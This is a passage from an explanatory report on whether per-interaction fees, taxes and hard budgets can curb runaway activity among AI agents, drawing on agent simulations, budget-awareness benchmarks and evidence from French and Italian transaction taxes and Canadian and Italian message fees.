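Leaving out the harm also makes it hard for any tax to appear beneficial. With the payoffs in the tax sweep, an interaction adds to the agents' surplus when p is above 0.375 but does more good than harm overall only when p is above 0.64. If a tax prevented an interaction with p = 0.5, the agents would lose a surplus of 0.5 and other people would avoid an expected harm of 1.5, but SWARM would record a fall in welfare.

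### Agents that could adapt

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their scripted agents treat taxes and freezes as accounting penalties. An opportunistic agent doesn't make fewer low-value proposals when each one costs more, and a threshold dancer doesn't look for a way around the tax. The sweep therefore shows how a tax affects agents that ignore it, apart from any effects through the simulation's other rules.

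Another companion experiment combined an adaptive standard for accepting interactions with a charge for harm. Toxicity fell by 34 percent, and welfare recovered by 137 percent when agents paid the full charge. These results were better than those under a fixed standard. Welfare recovered further when agents could also improve their work after a rejection. The charge was proportional to expected harm, so the experiment supports a Pigouvian fee more than a flat tax. The acceptance rule may account for much of the improvement, because raising the charge without it had left toxicity unchanged.

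Aiersilan and Savitt also connected SWARM to real language models, mainly to check whether its measurements still worked. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, earned almost the same average payoff as the scripted agents but made 305 proposals, about eight times as many. The scripted agents are therefore a poor guide to how much traffic language models generate. In a market with deceptive partners, agents running on GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 proposals, so a tax would have had few deals left to discourage.

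### Hard budgets

Hard limits have more experimental support than taxes. Ye and Tan, whose paper opens with the $47,000 loop, ran four experiments in which software stopped agents when they reached a limit. All four used versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The pair attempted 70 programming problems under two sets of rules. With limits, they had at most 50,000 tokens, three rounds of revision and six calls to the model, and they received regular updates on their usage. Without these limits, they could take up to six rounds and received no updates.

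| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Standard deviation of tokens | about 72,700 | about 3,200 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The limits cut token use by 90 percent and nearly eliminated very expensive runs. Enforcing the token budget cannot have caused this, because even one run of 50,000 tokens among the 70 limited runs would have made the variance three times as large as Ye and Tan report. The savings must have come from the caps on rounds and calls, from telling the agents about their budget, or from both. The number of calls only halved, so the average call also used about 80 percent fewer tokens. Some of that drop follows from shorter conversations, since an agent usually rereads the earlier messages at each call.

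The agents with a budget solved 37 of the 70 problems, and those without one solved 42. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss in performance. The comparison also understates what limits could do against a runaway loop, because even the agents without a budget had to stop after six rounds.

A second experiment gave a team of three agents 50 topics to research. A coordinator divided a budget of 100,000 tokens among them and allowed the researcher six web searches. The shares never added up to more than the total, though this mainly confirms that the software checked them. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. Ye and Tan explain that a call's token count is known only after the call to the model has finished. The software can therefore block the next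 call but can't cut short the current one, so a limit has to leave room for one very large call.

In 24 exercises on writing public statements during a crisis, agents with limits used 23 percent fewer tokens than agents without them, and the quality was statistically indistinguishable. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, while its counterpart finished the same task because a limit ended the loop.

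Tight limits can also prevent useful work. Ye and Tan gave agents 50 logic puzzles under different limits on time and reasoning. The agents solved 70 percent with eight seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86 percent with thirty seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning. They ran out of time on 26 percent of puzzles under the tighter limit and on 10 percent under the looser one.

### Do agents economise when they know the price?

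A fee works only if the agent or its operator responds to the price. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 304 tasks, each with a budget and a list of prices in made-up units. A search of local documents cost 18 units, a web search 70 and a request to a specialised research agent 260. Some tasks needed the expensive option, while a cheap search was enough for others.

Some agents spent too much and others too little. On questions that a cheap search could answer, agents running on Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget 74 percent of the time, and those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 spent little but often guessed from memory, and only 25 percent of its answers to these questions were right. It never used the research agent on the 115 questions that needed it. One of those questions was which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers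 to. The research agent could have found the answer for a total of 322 units, within the budget of 480, but GPT-5.4 spent 228 on ordinary searches and gave up.

Wu and colleagues then varied GPT-5.4's budget. Only the smallest budget was too low to pay for the research agent. An agent that took account of its budget should have used the research agent much more often once it could afford to, but GPT-5.4's rate of use rose only from 0 to 3 percent. The experiment varied the budget, not the prices, so it does not directly measure the response to a fee. But an agent that hardly reacts to whether it can afford something may not react much to a small price increase either.

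Reminding agents how much money they have left doesn't reliably stop them from overspending. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) put prices on the tools in an existing benchmark and, after every call, told agents how much remained. Strong models still often overspent because they retried failed calls or searched without making progress. More advanced reasoning models usually kept to the budget but became so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than it allowed. A fee could therefore fail to restrain agents stuck in a loop while making careful agents give up useful work.

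Liu and colleagues got better results with a separate planning program that checks each purchase before the agent makes it. The program predicts the remaining steps and divides the price of each by its chance of success to allow for retries. A $2 search with a 25 percent chance of success counts as $8. If the expected total exceeds the remaining budget, the program blocks the purchase and prompts the agent to make another plan. With these checks, the agents stayed within budget and completed more tasks, including when prices changed.

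More capable agents are not necessarily much better at predicting how much of their budget they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate, as they worked, how much more of their budget they would use and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35. Stopping early based on these predictions would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed attempts. Further training made agents better at warning and stopping.

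Some models do use fewer tokens when told to. Ye and Tan cite a 2024 method called TALE, which states a token budget in the instructions. It cut token use by 68 percent and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent, but the models often exceeded tight budgets. Together, these experiments suggest that adding a price to each message is unlikely to be enough, and that a fee will work better if developers train agents to respond to it or operators add an external check on their spending. All of this evidence comes from agents working on assigned tasks, and agents bargaining with one another might respond differently.

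### The missing experiment

None of these experiments started a runaway loop and then varied the fee. SWARM's agents made proposals on a schedule, and one proposal did not set off others. Ye and Tan capped the number of rounds even for their unlimited coding agents, and agents' messages could not multiply in the tests of budget awareness.

Putting language models in a market may not by itself produce a cascade. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested them in a standard laboratory market where human traders often create bubbles, with prices far above an asset's known value. The models traded more consistently than people and did not reliably reproduce the large bubbles, so a fee would have had little to prevent.

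*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a market where language models traded alongside simulated traders who bought and sold at random. When the language models had accurate information, prices moved closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced the random traders. A fee might have done harm in that case, because driving the language models out would have made prices less accurate.

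The simulated crash in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) is a more promising setting for testing friction costs. One large trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which alone lowers the price by 9.2 percent before it recovers. When volatility is high, each share sold can move the price by as much as five times the usual amount, so selling can make further selling more damaging. The simulation's controls include a ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sharp fall, a limit of 300 shares per agent and a five-minute pause in trading. Researchers could add a fee per order to the same market and compare it with these controls.

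Friction costs should also be compared with other mechanisms, such as mediation. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and She (2026) found that mediation let a simulated marketplace recover under sustained attack and kept honest agents' gains positive. Irwin (2026) recommends simulating a related policy, a tax on the tokens that AI systems process.

A useful test would begin with agents whose messages each trigger more than one further message on average. It would repeat the run with different fees. Some agents would see the fee before each message, while others would only have it deducted from their budget. Another group would face a cap that blocks the same share of messages as the fee deters. Researchers would need to measure total messages, total harm and the value of completed tasks, and treat the fee revenue as a transfer, which is neither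 a gain nor a loss overall.

Five runs per setting, as in SWARM, would be too few to test whether a fee stops runaway chains of messages. If each message triggers 1.2 more on average, the chains would still die out by chance in all five runs without a fee about 15 percent of the time, leaving nothing for a fee to stop. It takes 13 runs to bring that risk below 1 percent.

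## Do transaction taxes make financial markets less volatile?

Transaction taxes reduce trading, but most studies find that they have little effect on volatility. The researchers at Google DeepMind modelled their micro-tax for AI agents on the Tobin tax, and there is far more evidence about such taxes in financial markets than among AI agents. Britain, for example, has taxed share purchases since 1694. Economists still disagree about whether these taxes should raise or lower volatility, because there are good arguments for both.

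### The case for a tax

*The stock market effects of a securities transaction tax* (Cappelletti, Guazzarotti and Tommasino, 2016) traces the idea of curbing speculation with a transaction tax to John Maynard Keynes. He wrote in 1936 that casinos should be "inaccessible and expensive" and that perhaps stock exchanges should be too, and he suggested a substantial tax on all share transactions in the United States. Tobin later applied the idea to currencies. According to Rosenthal, Thomas and Wang, who modelled the effects of transaction taxes, Tobin proposed a rate of 1 percent and hoped to "throw sand in the wheels of the market".

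A transaction tax costs frequent traders the most. If the tax is 0.2 percent of each purchase, an investor who keeps a share for ten years pays the equivalent of 0.02 percent a year. A trader who reinvests the same money on each of 250 trading days pays about 50 percent a year. The tax therefore hardly affects long-term investors but makes most short-term strategies unprofitable.

In 1989 Joseph Stiglitz, and separately Lawrence and Victoria Summers, argued that prices would be steadier without much of this short-term trading. They were concerned about noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to what a company is worth, such as a price rise the day before. Their orders push prices away from the shares' true value. *Financial Transactions Taxes* (2020), in the Cato Journal, notes that Summers and Summers called their case "cautious". They also thought finance was attracting too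 many talented graduates.

### The case against

Critics such as William Schwert and Paul Seguin expect a tax to drive out traders who keep prices steady. Suppose a share is worth $10.00 but sells for $9.99. An informed trader could buy it and help push the price back up, but a 0.2 percent tax would cost about two cents, more than the one-cent gain, so small pricing errors would last longer.

The tax also affects market makers. If the bid-ask spread on a $10 share is two cents, a 0.2 percent tax on purchases would take all of it. Without an exemption, market makers would have to widen the spread or stop trading, and each order would then move the price more.

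Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, distinguish two effects of a transaction tax. The composition effect is the benefit of having a smaller share of noise traders in the market. The liquidity effect is the harm from having fewer traders overall, since even noise traders give others someone to trade with.

### Why it matters who leaves

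A simple example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose N noise traders each buy or sell q shares at random, and it takes D shares to move the price by 1 percent. Many of their orders cancel out, so the typical price move that noise traders cause, in percent, is

q√N / D

With 100 noise traders, orders of 100 shares each and D = 1,000 shares, the typical move is 1 percent. If a tax drives out 36 of the noise traders and nobody else, the move falls to 0.8 percent. But if D also falls by 36 percent, to 640 shares, the move rises to 1.25 percent. With 36 noise traders gone, the tax makes prices steadier only if D falls by less than 20 percent.

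In this example, volatility therefore rises when noise traders and liquidity fall by the same proportion, because the orders of independent noise traders largely cancel out. If the noise traders all copied one another, their orders would add up, and the typical move would be qN / D. Losing 36 percent of both would then leave volatility unchanged. A tax is therefore more promising where traders follow the crowd, as language-model agents did when they recommended songs.

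Economists have built fuller models with similar conclusions. *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2014) describes a 1998 model by Harald Hau in which each new trader helps the market absorb shocks but also adds noise. Too many traders enter, so a tax on entry can make prices steadier and more accurate. In other models, extra liquidity reduces volatility in a quiet market, but speculation increases it in a very busy one. If so, the same tax could reduce volatility in a busy market and increase it in a quiet one.

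Robert Bloomfield, Maureen O'Hara and Gideon Saar tested a transaction tax in a laboratory market in 2009. The tax was supposed to discourage noise traders, but in this experiment it reduced trading by noise traders and informed traders roughly equally. Spreads and the effect of each order on the price did not change, and prices reflected the available information about as well as before.

### Evidence from before 2012

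Sweden introduced a 1 percent tax on share trades in 1984 and doubled it in 1986. Steven Umlauf found in 1993 that share prices fell and trading dropped sharply, partly because trades moved to London. Cappelletti and colleagues report that he found no clear change in volatility, even relative to the New York Stock Exchange.

American and British shares were a poor guide to what would have happened in Sweden without the tax. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk calculate that daily returns in Sweden had a correlation of only 9 percent with those in the United States and 20 percent with those in Britain. They add that the Swedish government introduced the tax for political reasons, so investors may also have been reacting to the political situation.

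The best-known evidence against Tobin's view comes from a cut in trading costs. In 1975 the main American stock exchanges stopped fixing brokers' commissions, which then fell considerably. Charles Jones and Paul Seguin compared shares on these exchanges with shares on Nasdaq, where the rules had not changed. Volatility in the two groups had moved roughly one for one before the reform, but afterwards volatility on the exchanges fell to 75 percent of its level on Nasdaq.

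If lower trading costs made prices steadier, a tax should make them more volatile. But companies on Nasdaq may have reacted differently from those listed elsewhere to other events in the mid-1970s, because companies could choose where to list and Nasdaq had lighter reporting requirements. Shinhua Liu and Zhen Zhu applied the same method to the deregulation of Japanese commissions in 1999 and found that volatility rose.

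The French stock market once let investors trade certain shares and settle at the end of the month, which made it cheaper for small investors to speculate. Thierry Foucault, David Sraer and David Thesmar found that when the market ended this arrangement, volatility fell in the affected shares compared with shares that investors already had to pay for immediately. This supports Stiglitz's argument, because the higher cost fell mainly on small investors, whom economists often regard as noise traders. A general transaction tax targets them less precisely.

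Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk list eleven earlier studies of volatility. Six were inconclusive or found no significant effect. Four found that higher trading costs increased volatility, at least for some shares, and the study of French small investors found a decrease. Three of the four that found an increase had no untaxed comparison group, including a study of China's 1997 tax rise from 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Governments often introduce these taxes when prices are already unstable, so without such a group, researchers can mistake volatility that prompted a tax for volatility that the tax caused.

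*Financial Transaction Taxes* (2016), a review from the Brookings Institution, also concludes that the taxes clearly reduce trading but that the evidence on volatility is mixed. According to the review, it was unclear how much of the lost trading had been speculation and how much had provided liquidity. The taxes France introduced in 2012 and Italy introduced in 2013 allowed much better tests.

### How the French and Italian taxes work

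Both taxes apply only to shares in larger companies, so researchers can compare taxed and untaxed shares in the same country.

| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 August 2012 | 1 March 2013 |
| Initial rate on share purchases | 0.2% | 0.12% on exchanges and similar platforms, 0.22% elsewhere |
| Companies covered | French companies worth over €1 billion | Italian companies worth over €500 million |
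| Derivatives on these shares | Exempt | Taxed from September 2013 |
| Market making | Exempt | Exempt |
| Positions closed the same day | Exempt | Exempt |

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. They let investors bet on a share price without buying the share. Both taxes apply wherever the trade takes place, so moving to a foreign exchange is a poor way to avoid them.

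The tax applies only to the shares that a buyer has added by the end of the day. A trader who buys 10,000 shares in the morning and sells 9,000 before the close pays tax on 1,000, and one who sells all 10,000 pays nothing. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) points out that this favours day trading. A speculator who used to hold shares for three days can avoid the tax by selling them the same day.

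France exempted market making from its transaction tax to protect liquidity. Eichfelder and colleagues cite research showing that market makers submit about 70 percent of new orders on Euronext, the exchange where the taxed French shares trade. France also introduced a separate levy of 0.01 percent on orders that high-frequency traders quickly cancel or change. The levy applied only to firms based in France and above a high threshold, and it raised no revenue in 2012.

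The main tax therefore does not directly affect most of the fast trading that resembles rapid exchanges between AI agents. The DeepMind researchers' proposed micro-tax would apply to every interaction, including much of the activity that France and Italy left untaxed.

### What happened in France

Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk compared taxed and untaxed shares for six months before and six months after the French tax. They used the difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by a measure with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, if trading fell by 25 percent in taxed shares and 5 percent in untaxed ones, they would attribute the difference of 20 percentage points to the tax.

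All three comparisons used shares on Euronext. The first compared 59 large French companies with 40 large foreign ones. The other two compared 29 medium-sized French companies with 49 smaller, untaxed French ones and then with 66 foreign ones. Trading in the taxed shares fell by 19, 23 and 29 percent in the three comparisons. The bid-ask spread widened a little in the first two but not in the third. The amount of trading needed to move the price by 1 percent did not change consistently.

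The study measured volatility in five ways, including the size of daily price changes and the gap between each day's highest and lowest prices, and found no significant effect. The standard errors rule out a large effect on the biggest companies' shares. The tax could plausibly have reduced the average size of these shares' daily price changes by up to about 10 percent or increased it by up to about 6 percent. The range is wider for medium-sized companies.

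The Paris School of Economics, in a summary of this research, adds that volatility did fall in the taxed shares in the second half of 2012, but by a similar proportion in the untaxed ones. Looking only at the taxed shares would have made a general fall in volatility look like an effect of the tax.

Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk think the tax probably drove out both rational traders and noise traders, so the two effects cancelled out, though their data did not show who had stopped trading. They conclude that the tax did no serious harm but did not work as a Pigouvian tax on volatility.

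### Who stopped trading

Colliard and Hoffmann had data that separated traders into three groups by speed. They found that trading fell by about 10 percent overall, a smaller fall than Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk found. The most actively traded shares, for which Euronext paid high-frequency traders rebates to supply liquidity, were only slightly affected. Trading in the other taxed shares fell by 20 percent, and those shares became significantly harder to trade cheaply without moving the price.

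High-frequency traders cut their activity by 35 percent, more than either of the other groups, although they were effectively exempt from the tax. Spreads had widened, so trading immediately at the available prices was less profitable. Other investors were also trading less, which left fewer chances to act as a middleman or profit from small price differences. A fee on AI agents could also reduce the activity of exempt intermediaries by taking away their customers.

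The tax also shifted institutional ownership of French shares from investors that traded often towards those that traded rarely. Keynes might have welcomed this, and Colliard and Hoffmann suggest it could improve how the companies are run. But they found no evidence that driving out short-term traders had made the market work better. The evidence supported the critics' view that lower trading volume reduces liquidity, though the harm was small in the most actively traded shares.

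In an earlier comparison of French and Dutch shares, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2013) found no significant lasting effect on spreads or on volatility within the day. It thought the exemption for market making was the most likely reason liquidity had not fallen.

### Buying before the deadline

Some of the apparent fall in trading may have come from investors buying early to avoid the tax, which the French parliament approved on 14 March 2012, more than four months before it took effect. Eichfelder and colleagues compared the taxed shares with large British and German ones, using the months before the vote as a baseline. Trading in the taxed shares was 7 percent higher than expected between the vote and the start of the tax, then 15 percent lower than expected in August. After August, they found no statistically significant reduction.

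When Eichfelder and colleagues ignored the early buying, they estimated a lasting fall in trading of 9.7 percent, close to Colliard and Hoffmann's figure. A study that treats June and July as normal will exaggerate the later fall, because trading was unusually high in those months. But Colliard and Hoffmann had looked for early buying and found none. Eichfelder and colleagues still estimated a fall of nearly 10 percent for the less actively traded shares, though the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. In some alternative tests, the fall was significant and ranged from 10 to 14 percent.

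Untaxed shares on the same exchange may also make a poor comparison group. Eichfelder and colleagues found that trading in the most liquid untaxed shares rose by almost 18 percent in the longer run, apparently because investors switched to them from taxed shares. Comparing the two groups would count each switch twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk repeated their tests with German shares as the comparison group and still found less trading and no effect on volatility.

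Yongheng Deng, Xin Liu and Shang-Jin Wei faced a similar problem in their 2018 study of a Chinese transaction tax. They compared taxed shares with untaxed shares in the same companies on another market, which has the advantage of keeping the underlying business the same. They argue that China's restrictions on moving money abroad prevented traders from switching between the markets, but Eichfelder and colleagues think money could still have shifted indirectly.

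In their main tests, Eichfelder and colleagues found no lasting effect on daily or weekly volatility in France. Some alternative tests suggested that monthly volatility fell by 10 percent, and by 16 percent in the less actively traded shares. In these tests, estimates of the fall in weekly volatility ranged from 8 to 15 percent.

The tax could plausibly work this way because it exempts trades closed within the day, so any direct effect should appear in speculation that lasts days or weeks. But Eichfelder and colleagues call the evidence weak, and when researchers try many measures and comparisons, some results will appear significant by chance.

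### Conflicting results in Italy

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how the Italian tax affected volatility. *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) compared 100 Italian companies with 120 German ones from 2011 to 2013. It found no meaningful effect on liquidity on the main Italian exchange, although trading outside exchanges, where the tax rate was higher, fell sharply. Volatility either fell or stayed the same.

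One of his measures was the variance of returns, which averaged about 6 for large Italian companies. It fell by 0.98 relative to Germany after the tax on shares began, and by another 0.62 after Italy extended the tax to derivatives. But it had risen by 1.36 the year before, when the exchange introduced a fee on excessive orders. The rise and fall may have had little to do with the fee or the tax, because the European debt crisis hit Italy much harder than Germany in 2012 and then eased.

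Capelle-Blancard also compared medium-sized taxed companies with smaller untaxed Italian ones, which faced the same crisis and the same disputed election in early 2013. In this comparison, the tax on shares had no significant effect on volatility, but volatility fell after Italy extended the tax to derivatives. He then compared 34 companies above the €500 million threshold with 28 below it. The taxed companies had lower volatility on two of the three measures and about the same liquidity.

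Cappelletti and colleagues studied about 240 Italian shares, about 70 of them taxed, in the year before the tax and the six months after it. They found that the tax widened the bid-ask spread by about half a percentage point and increased volatility by about 10 percent. They concluded that the tax discouraged informed traders, who had been keeping prices steady, and that this outweighed any benefit from having fewer noise traders.

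The result for spreads is weaker than it looks. The median spread fell from 2.10 to 1.30 percent of the price on untaxed shares and from 0.27 to 0.17 percent on taxed shares, a drop of nearly 40 percent in both cases. The fall was larger in percentage points on untaxed shares, 0.80 compared with 0.10, only because their spread started much wider.

The result for volatility does not have this problem. The typical daily fluctuation fell less in taxed shares (from 2.09 to 1.86 percent) than in untaxed ones (from 2.04 to 1.66 percent). But when Cappelletti and colleagues compared only companies near the €500 million threshold, the difference was no longer significant. This test had at most 17 companies, too few to detect a moderate effect.

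The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. Capelle-Blancard excluded companies worth less than €100 million, while Cappelletti and colleagues set no minimum size. Prices of very small companies can behave differently from those of large ones for many reasons. The two studies also covered different periods, and Cappelletti and colleagues' data ended before the tax on derivatives began. Neither study provides strong evidence that the Italian tax greatly raised or lowered volatility.

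### Recent increases

France raised its transaction tax to 0.3 percent in 2017 and to 0.4 percent on 1 April 2025. AMAFI's *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025) examines the latest increase by comparing 118 taxed French shares with shares in smaller French companies and with shares in Germany, Spain, Italy and Britain. AMAFI is an industry body that considers the tax harmful to French companies.

Trading in the taxed French shares fell below its early 2025 level, but stayed higher than before in untaxed French shares and in the other countries. Spreads on the taxed shares widened a little after parliament adopted the tax increase, then returned to levels similar to those elsewhere. Volatility followed the same path as in the other countries.

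The effect is hard to isolate because the United States announced steep new tariffs within days of the increase, and markets everywhere became turbulent. AMAFI compared medians without testing whether the differences were statistically significant, and Spain, Italy and Britain also have transaction taxes. But AMAFI had good reason to highlight any rise in volatility, so its failure to find one is some evidence that the increase didn't cause one. It attributes the steady prices and spreads to the exemptions for market making and day trading, which its members have an interest in keeping.

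Italy doubled its transaction tax rates on 1 January 2026. According to Clearstream (2026), a company that settles securities trades, the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2 percent on exchanges and from 0.2 to 0.4 percent elsewhere. The levy on high-frequency trading rose from 0.02 to 0.04 percent. Marini's *Budget Law 2026* describes the increase as a measure to curb speculation.

However, the tax on derivatives did not change, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *New Rules on the Tax Treatment of Dividends, Capital Gains*. Speculating on Italian shares through derivatives has therefore become relatively cheaper. Capelle-Blancard thinks that some traders switched to derivatives in 2013 and returned to shares when Italy taxed both.

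### Volatility and crashes

The studies of France and Italy measured ordinary fluctuations, but average volatility is a poor guide to the risk of a crash. A market whose prices have changed little for years can still be vulnerable to a sudden collapse, and large daily fluctuations can come from investors reacting to real news.

Some measures of volatility would barely register a flash crash. In the 2010 flash crash, most share prices recovered the same afternoon, so a measure that uses only closing prices would miss most of it. The gap between the day's highest and lowest prices would capture the crash, but if that gap is averaged over six months, one extreme day has little effect.

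Even a study that counted crashes would need to cover a very long period. Suppose the chance of a flash crash on any given day is 1 in 1,000, and a tax halves it. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk's data cover 127 trading days after the French tax began. Over those days, the chance of seeing no crash would be 88 percent without the tax and 94 percent with it. Studying more shares would hardly help, because a flash crash usually hits many of them at once.

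A tax like the French one would not have applied to the trading that made the 2010 crash worse, because the E-mini is a derivative and the high-frequency traders resold their contracts within seconds. The tax might still have affected these traders indirectly, as it did in France. With fewer of them in the market, the crash could have been milder, because fewer would have been passing contracts back and forth, or worse, because fewer would have been there to buy when the mutual fund's program began to sell.

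A better test would measure how strongly price changes trigger further price changes, as Filimonov and Sornette did for the E-mini. Researchers could estimate this effect for taxed and untaxed French shares before and after August 2012. If the tax weakened it, especially on turbulent days, that would be evidence that the tax protects against runaway dynamics, even if average volatility did not change.

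## What happened when exchanges charged for messages instead of trades?

Message fees began in Canada, Italy and Norway in 2012. Spreads then widened in Canada, and order books became thinner in Italy. Norway's fee, which had broad exemptions, did no measurable harm, possibly because it changed very little.

A message fee is a charge for the orders, changes and cancellations a trader sends to an exchange, whether or not a trade follows. It is the closest financial parallel to a per-interaction fee on AI agents. An agent that makes a million offers without agreeing a deal would pay nothing under a transaction tax, but could be charged for the offers under a message fee.

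Canada charged for every message. Italy and Norway charged only traders with a high order-to-trade ratio, which is the number of orders, changes and cancellations a trader sends for each completed trade.

| | Canada | Italy | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 April 2012 | 2 April 2012 | 1 September 2012 |
| Charge | About $0.00022 per message | €0.01 to €0.025 per order, up to €1,000 a day per firm | 0.05 kroner per message |
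| What counts | All messages | New orders above 100 per trade | Messages above 70 per trade |
| Counting period | Month | Day | Month |
| Exemptions | Some for registered market makers | None for useful orders | Orders left unchanged for over a second, and changes that improve the price or volume |

Supporters of such fees had two different aims, according to *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, a 2012 pilot study by the economists Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne for the Government Office for Science. Regulators worried about manipulation, such as placing orders to give a false impression of demand and cancelling them before anyone can trade. Exchanges and high-frequency trading firms wanted to stop badly written programs from wasting capacity. Friederich and Payne compare this second problem to email spam, which is more irritating than harmful.

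### The cost of a stale price

A message fee falls heavily on market makers because they have to keep changing their prices. On one group of Nordic exchanges, market making accounted for over 80 percent of high-frequency traders' orders, according to research cited in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015).

If a fee makes market makers update their prices less often, they will trade more often at stale prices, which no longer reflect the latest news. Suppose a market maker trades one share at a time, and 10 of every 100 trades are with someone quicker who has noticed that the price is stale. If each of these trades loses 5 cents, the market maker has to earn 50 cents on the other 90 to break even, or about 0.56 cents each. If updating less often raises the number of stale trades to 15, the other 85 have to earn 75 cents, or about 0.88 cents each. The market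 maker earns half the spread on an ordinary trade, so the spread has to widen from about 1.1 to 1.8 cents, before counting the fee itself.

A market maker can also limit its losses by offering fewer shares at each price. The spread then stays the same, but the order book becomes thinner and a large order moves the price more. Measuring only spreads would not reveal this effect.

Some AI agents would be in a similar position. A hotel's agent might send updated room prices to thousands of travellers' agents whenever a booking comes in. If each update costs money, the hotel will update less often and risk selling its last room too cheaply. It may respond by raising all its prices a little or by offering fewer rooms through agents.

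### Canada: a tiny fee and a large reaction

The Canadian fee came from the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada, a non-profit regulator that charges the industry for the cost of monitoring the markets. It based its charges on trading volume until April 2012, when it began basing them on each trader's share of all trades and all messages.

*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compared trading in 248 Canadian companies in March and April 2012. Messages fell from an average of 20.0 million a day to 14.6 million. The spread widened by about 9 percent, from roughly 3.1 to 3.4 cents on a $24 share.

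The total number of messages fell by about 30 percent, but the number of trades fell by only about 10 percent. The 30 percent drop in trades, quotes and cancellations reported in the study's abstract is the combined figure.

Malinova and colleagues classified 94 of 3,516 trader accounts as message-intensive. These accounts sent 84 percent of all messages in March. In April they sent 31 percent fewer messages, while everyone else sent only about 4 percent fewer by the study's figures, which is good evidence that the fee caused most of the drop. The message-intensive traders kept their share of trading, at a little over 18 percent of its value, so they could evidently trade as much as before, relative to others, with far fewer messages.

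The fee was too small to explain the wider spreads directly. The average message-intensive account sent about 50 messages for each trade, which would cost 1.1 cents. The new system also raised the charge for a trade of 200 shares from about 2.2 to 5.5 cents. Together, these changes added about 4.4 cents per trade, but the wider spread added about 24 cents to the cost of buying or selling 200 shares at $24.

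Stale prices could account for the difference. Malinova and colleagues measured how far the price moved against the trader whose waiting order was filled, over the five minutes after each trade. This loss grew by more than the spread did, so traders who supplied liquidity earned less per trade than before, even though they charged more. We would expect this if waiting orders were out of date more often. But five minutes is a long time for a high-frequency trader, so the measure may not show what happened to the fastest market makers.

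Traders may also have reacted strongly because they didn't know how much they would owe. The regulator divided its costs among them, and the bill for April arrived in May. To predict it, a trader had to guess how many messages everyone else would send. If the total number of messages fell by 30 percent and the costs stayed the same, the fee per message would rise by 43 percent. A fee announced in advance at the same rate might have had a smaller effect.

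### Who paid in Canada

Small investors lost out, but not in the way the wider spread would suggest. Malinova and colleagues had data identifying many of the accounts used by retail investors, individuals who trade through a broker. They also identified 109 accounts that had built up very large positions and called these accounts institutions.

A market order trades immediately at the best available price, while a limit order waits in the order book at a price the trader has chosen. For every $10,000 traded with market orders, institutions paid about 49 cents more because of the wider spread. Retail investors had no statistically significant increase in this cost.

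But almost half of retail trading used limit orders, and after the fee, prices moved further against retail investors once those orders were filled. Malinova and colleagues had expected only fast traders to suffer more from stale prices, because slow traders could already do little to avoid them. Overall, retail investors' returns, measured from the time of each trade to the end of the day, fell by about $3.90 per $10,000 traded.

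Institutions used more market orders, and their returns on these orders rose by $5.20 per $10,000. Their overall returns did not change significantly. One possible explanation is that market makers had been filling many of the well-informed orders from institutions. When market makers updated their quotes less often or pulled back, small investors may have filled more of those orders. The two groups overlap, though, because institutions often manage small investors' savings.

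The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. It adjusts for an American measure of expected volatility, but otherwise attributes the difference between March and April to the fee. The average value of trading in each company fell by almost a quarter between those months, and quieter markets often have wider spreads. Malinova and colleagues know of no other event that could have caused the fall in messages. They also cite a later study that found wider spreads on a smaller Canadian exchange over 19 months. The fall in messages is therefore better established than the size of the increase in spreads.

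### Italy: thinner order books

The Italian exchange introduced its fee at the request of Consob, the national financial regulator. Consob's head argued that high-frequency traders could mislead others about the true number of orders by suddenly cancelling theirs.

Each trade allowed a firm to send 100 orders without charge, and each order beyond that allowance cost one cent. A firm that made 100 trades in a day and sent 15,000 orders would exceed its allowance by 5,000 and pay €50. The charge per order was about sixty times the Canadian one, but the daily cap of €1,000 made it weaker for the heaviest users. A firm reached the cap after 100,000 excess orders, and every further order that day was free.

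The fee still seems to have had a large effect on the few firms it targeted. Friederich and Payne report that Consob found only seven of perhaps 90 firms had been averaging more than 100 orders per trade, with one averaging 1,947. After the fee began, the average ratio of orders to trades, which had been between 30 and 200, fell to 10 or less, and almost nobody had to pay. Friederich and Payne suspect that firms feared stricter rules if they ignored the fee. If so, the drop in Italy reflects pressure from the regulator as much as the fee itself.

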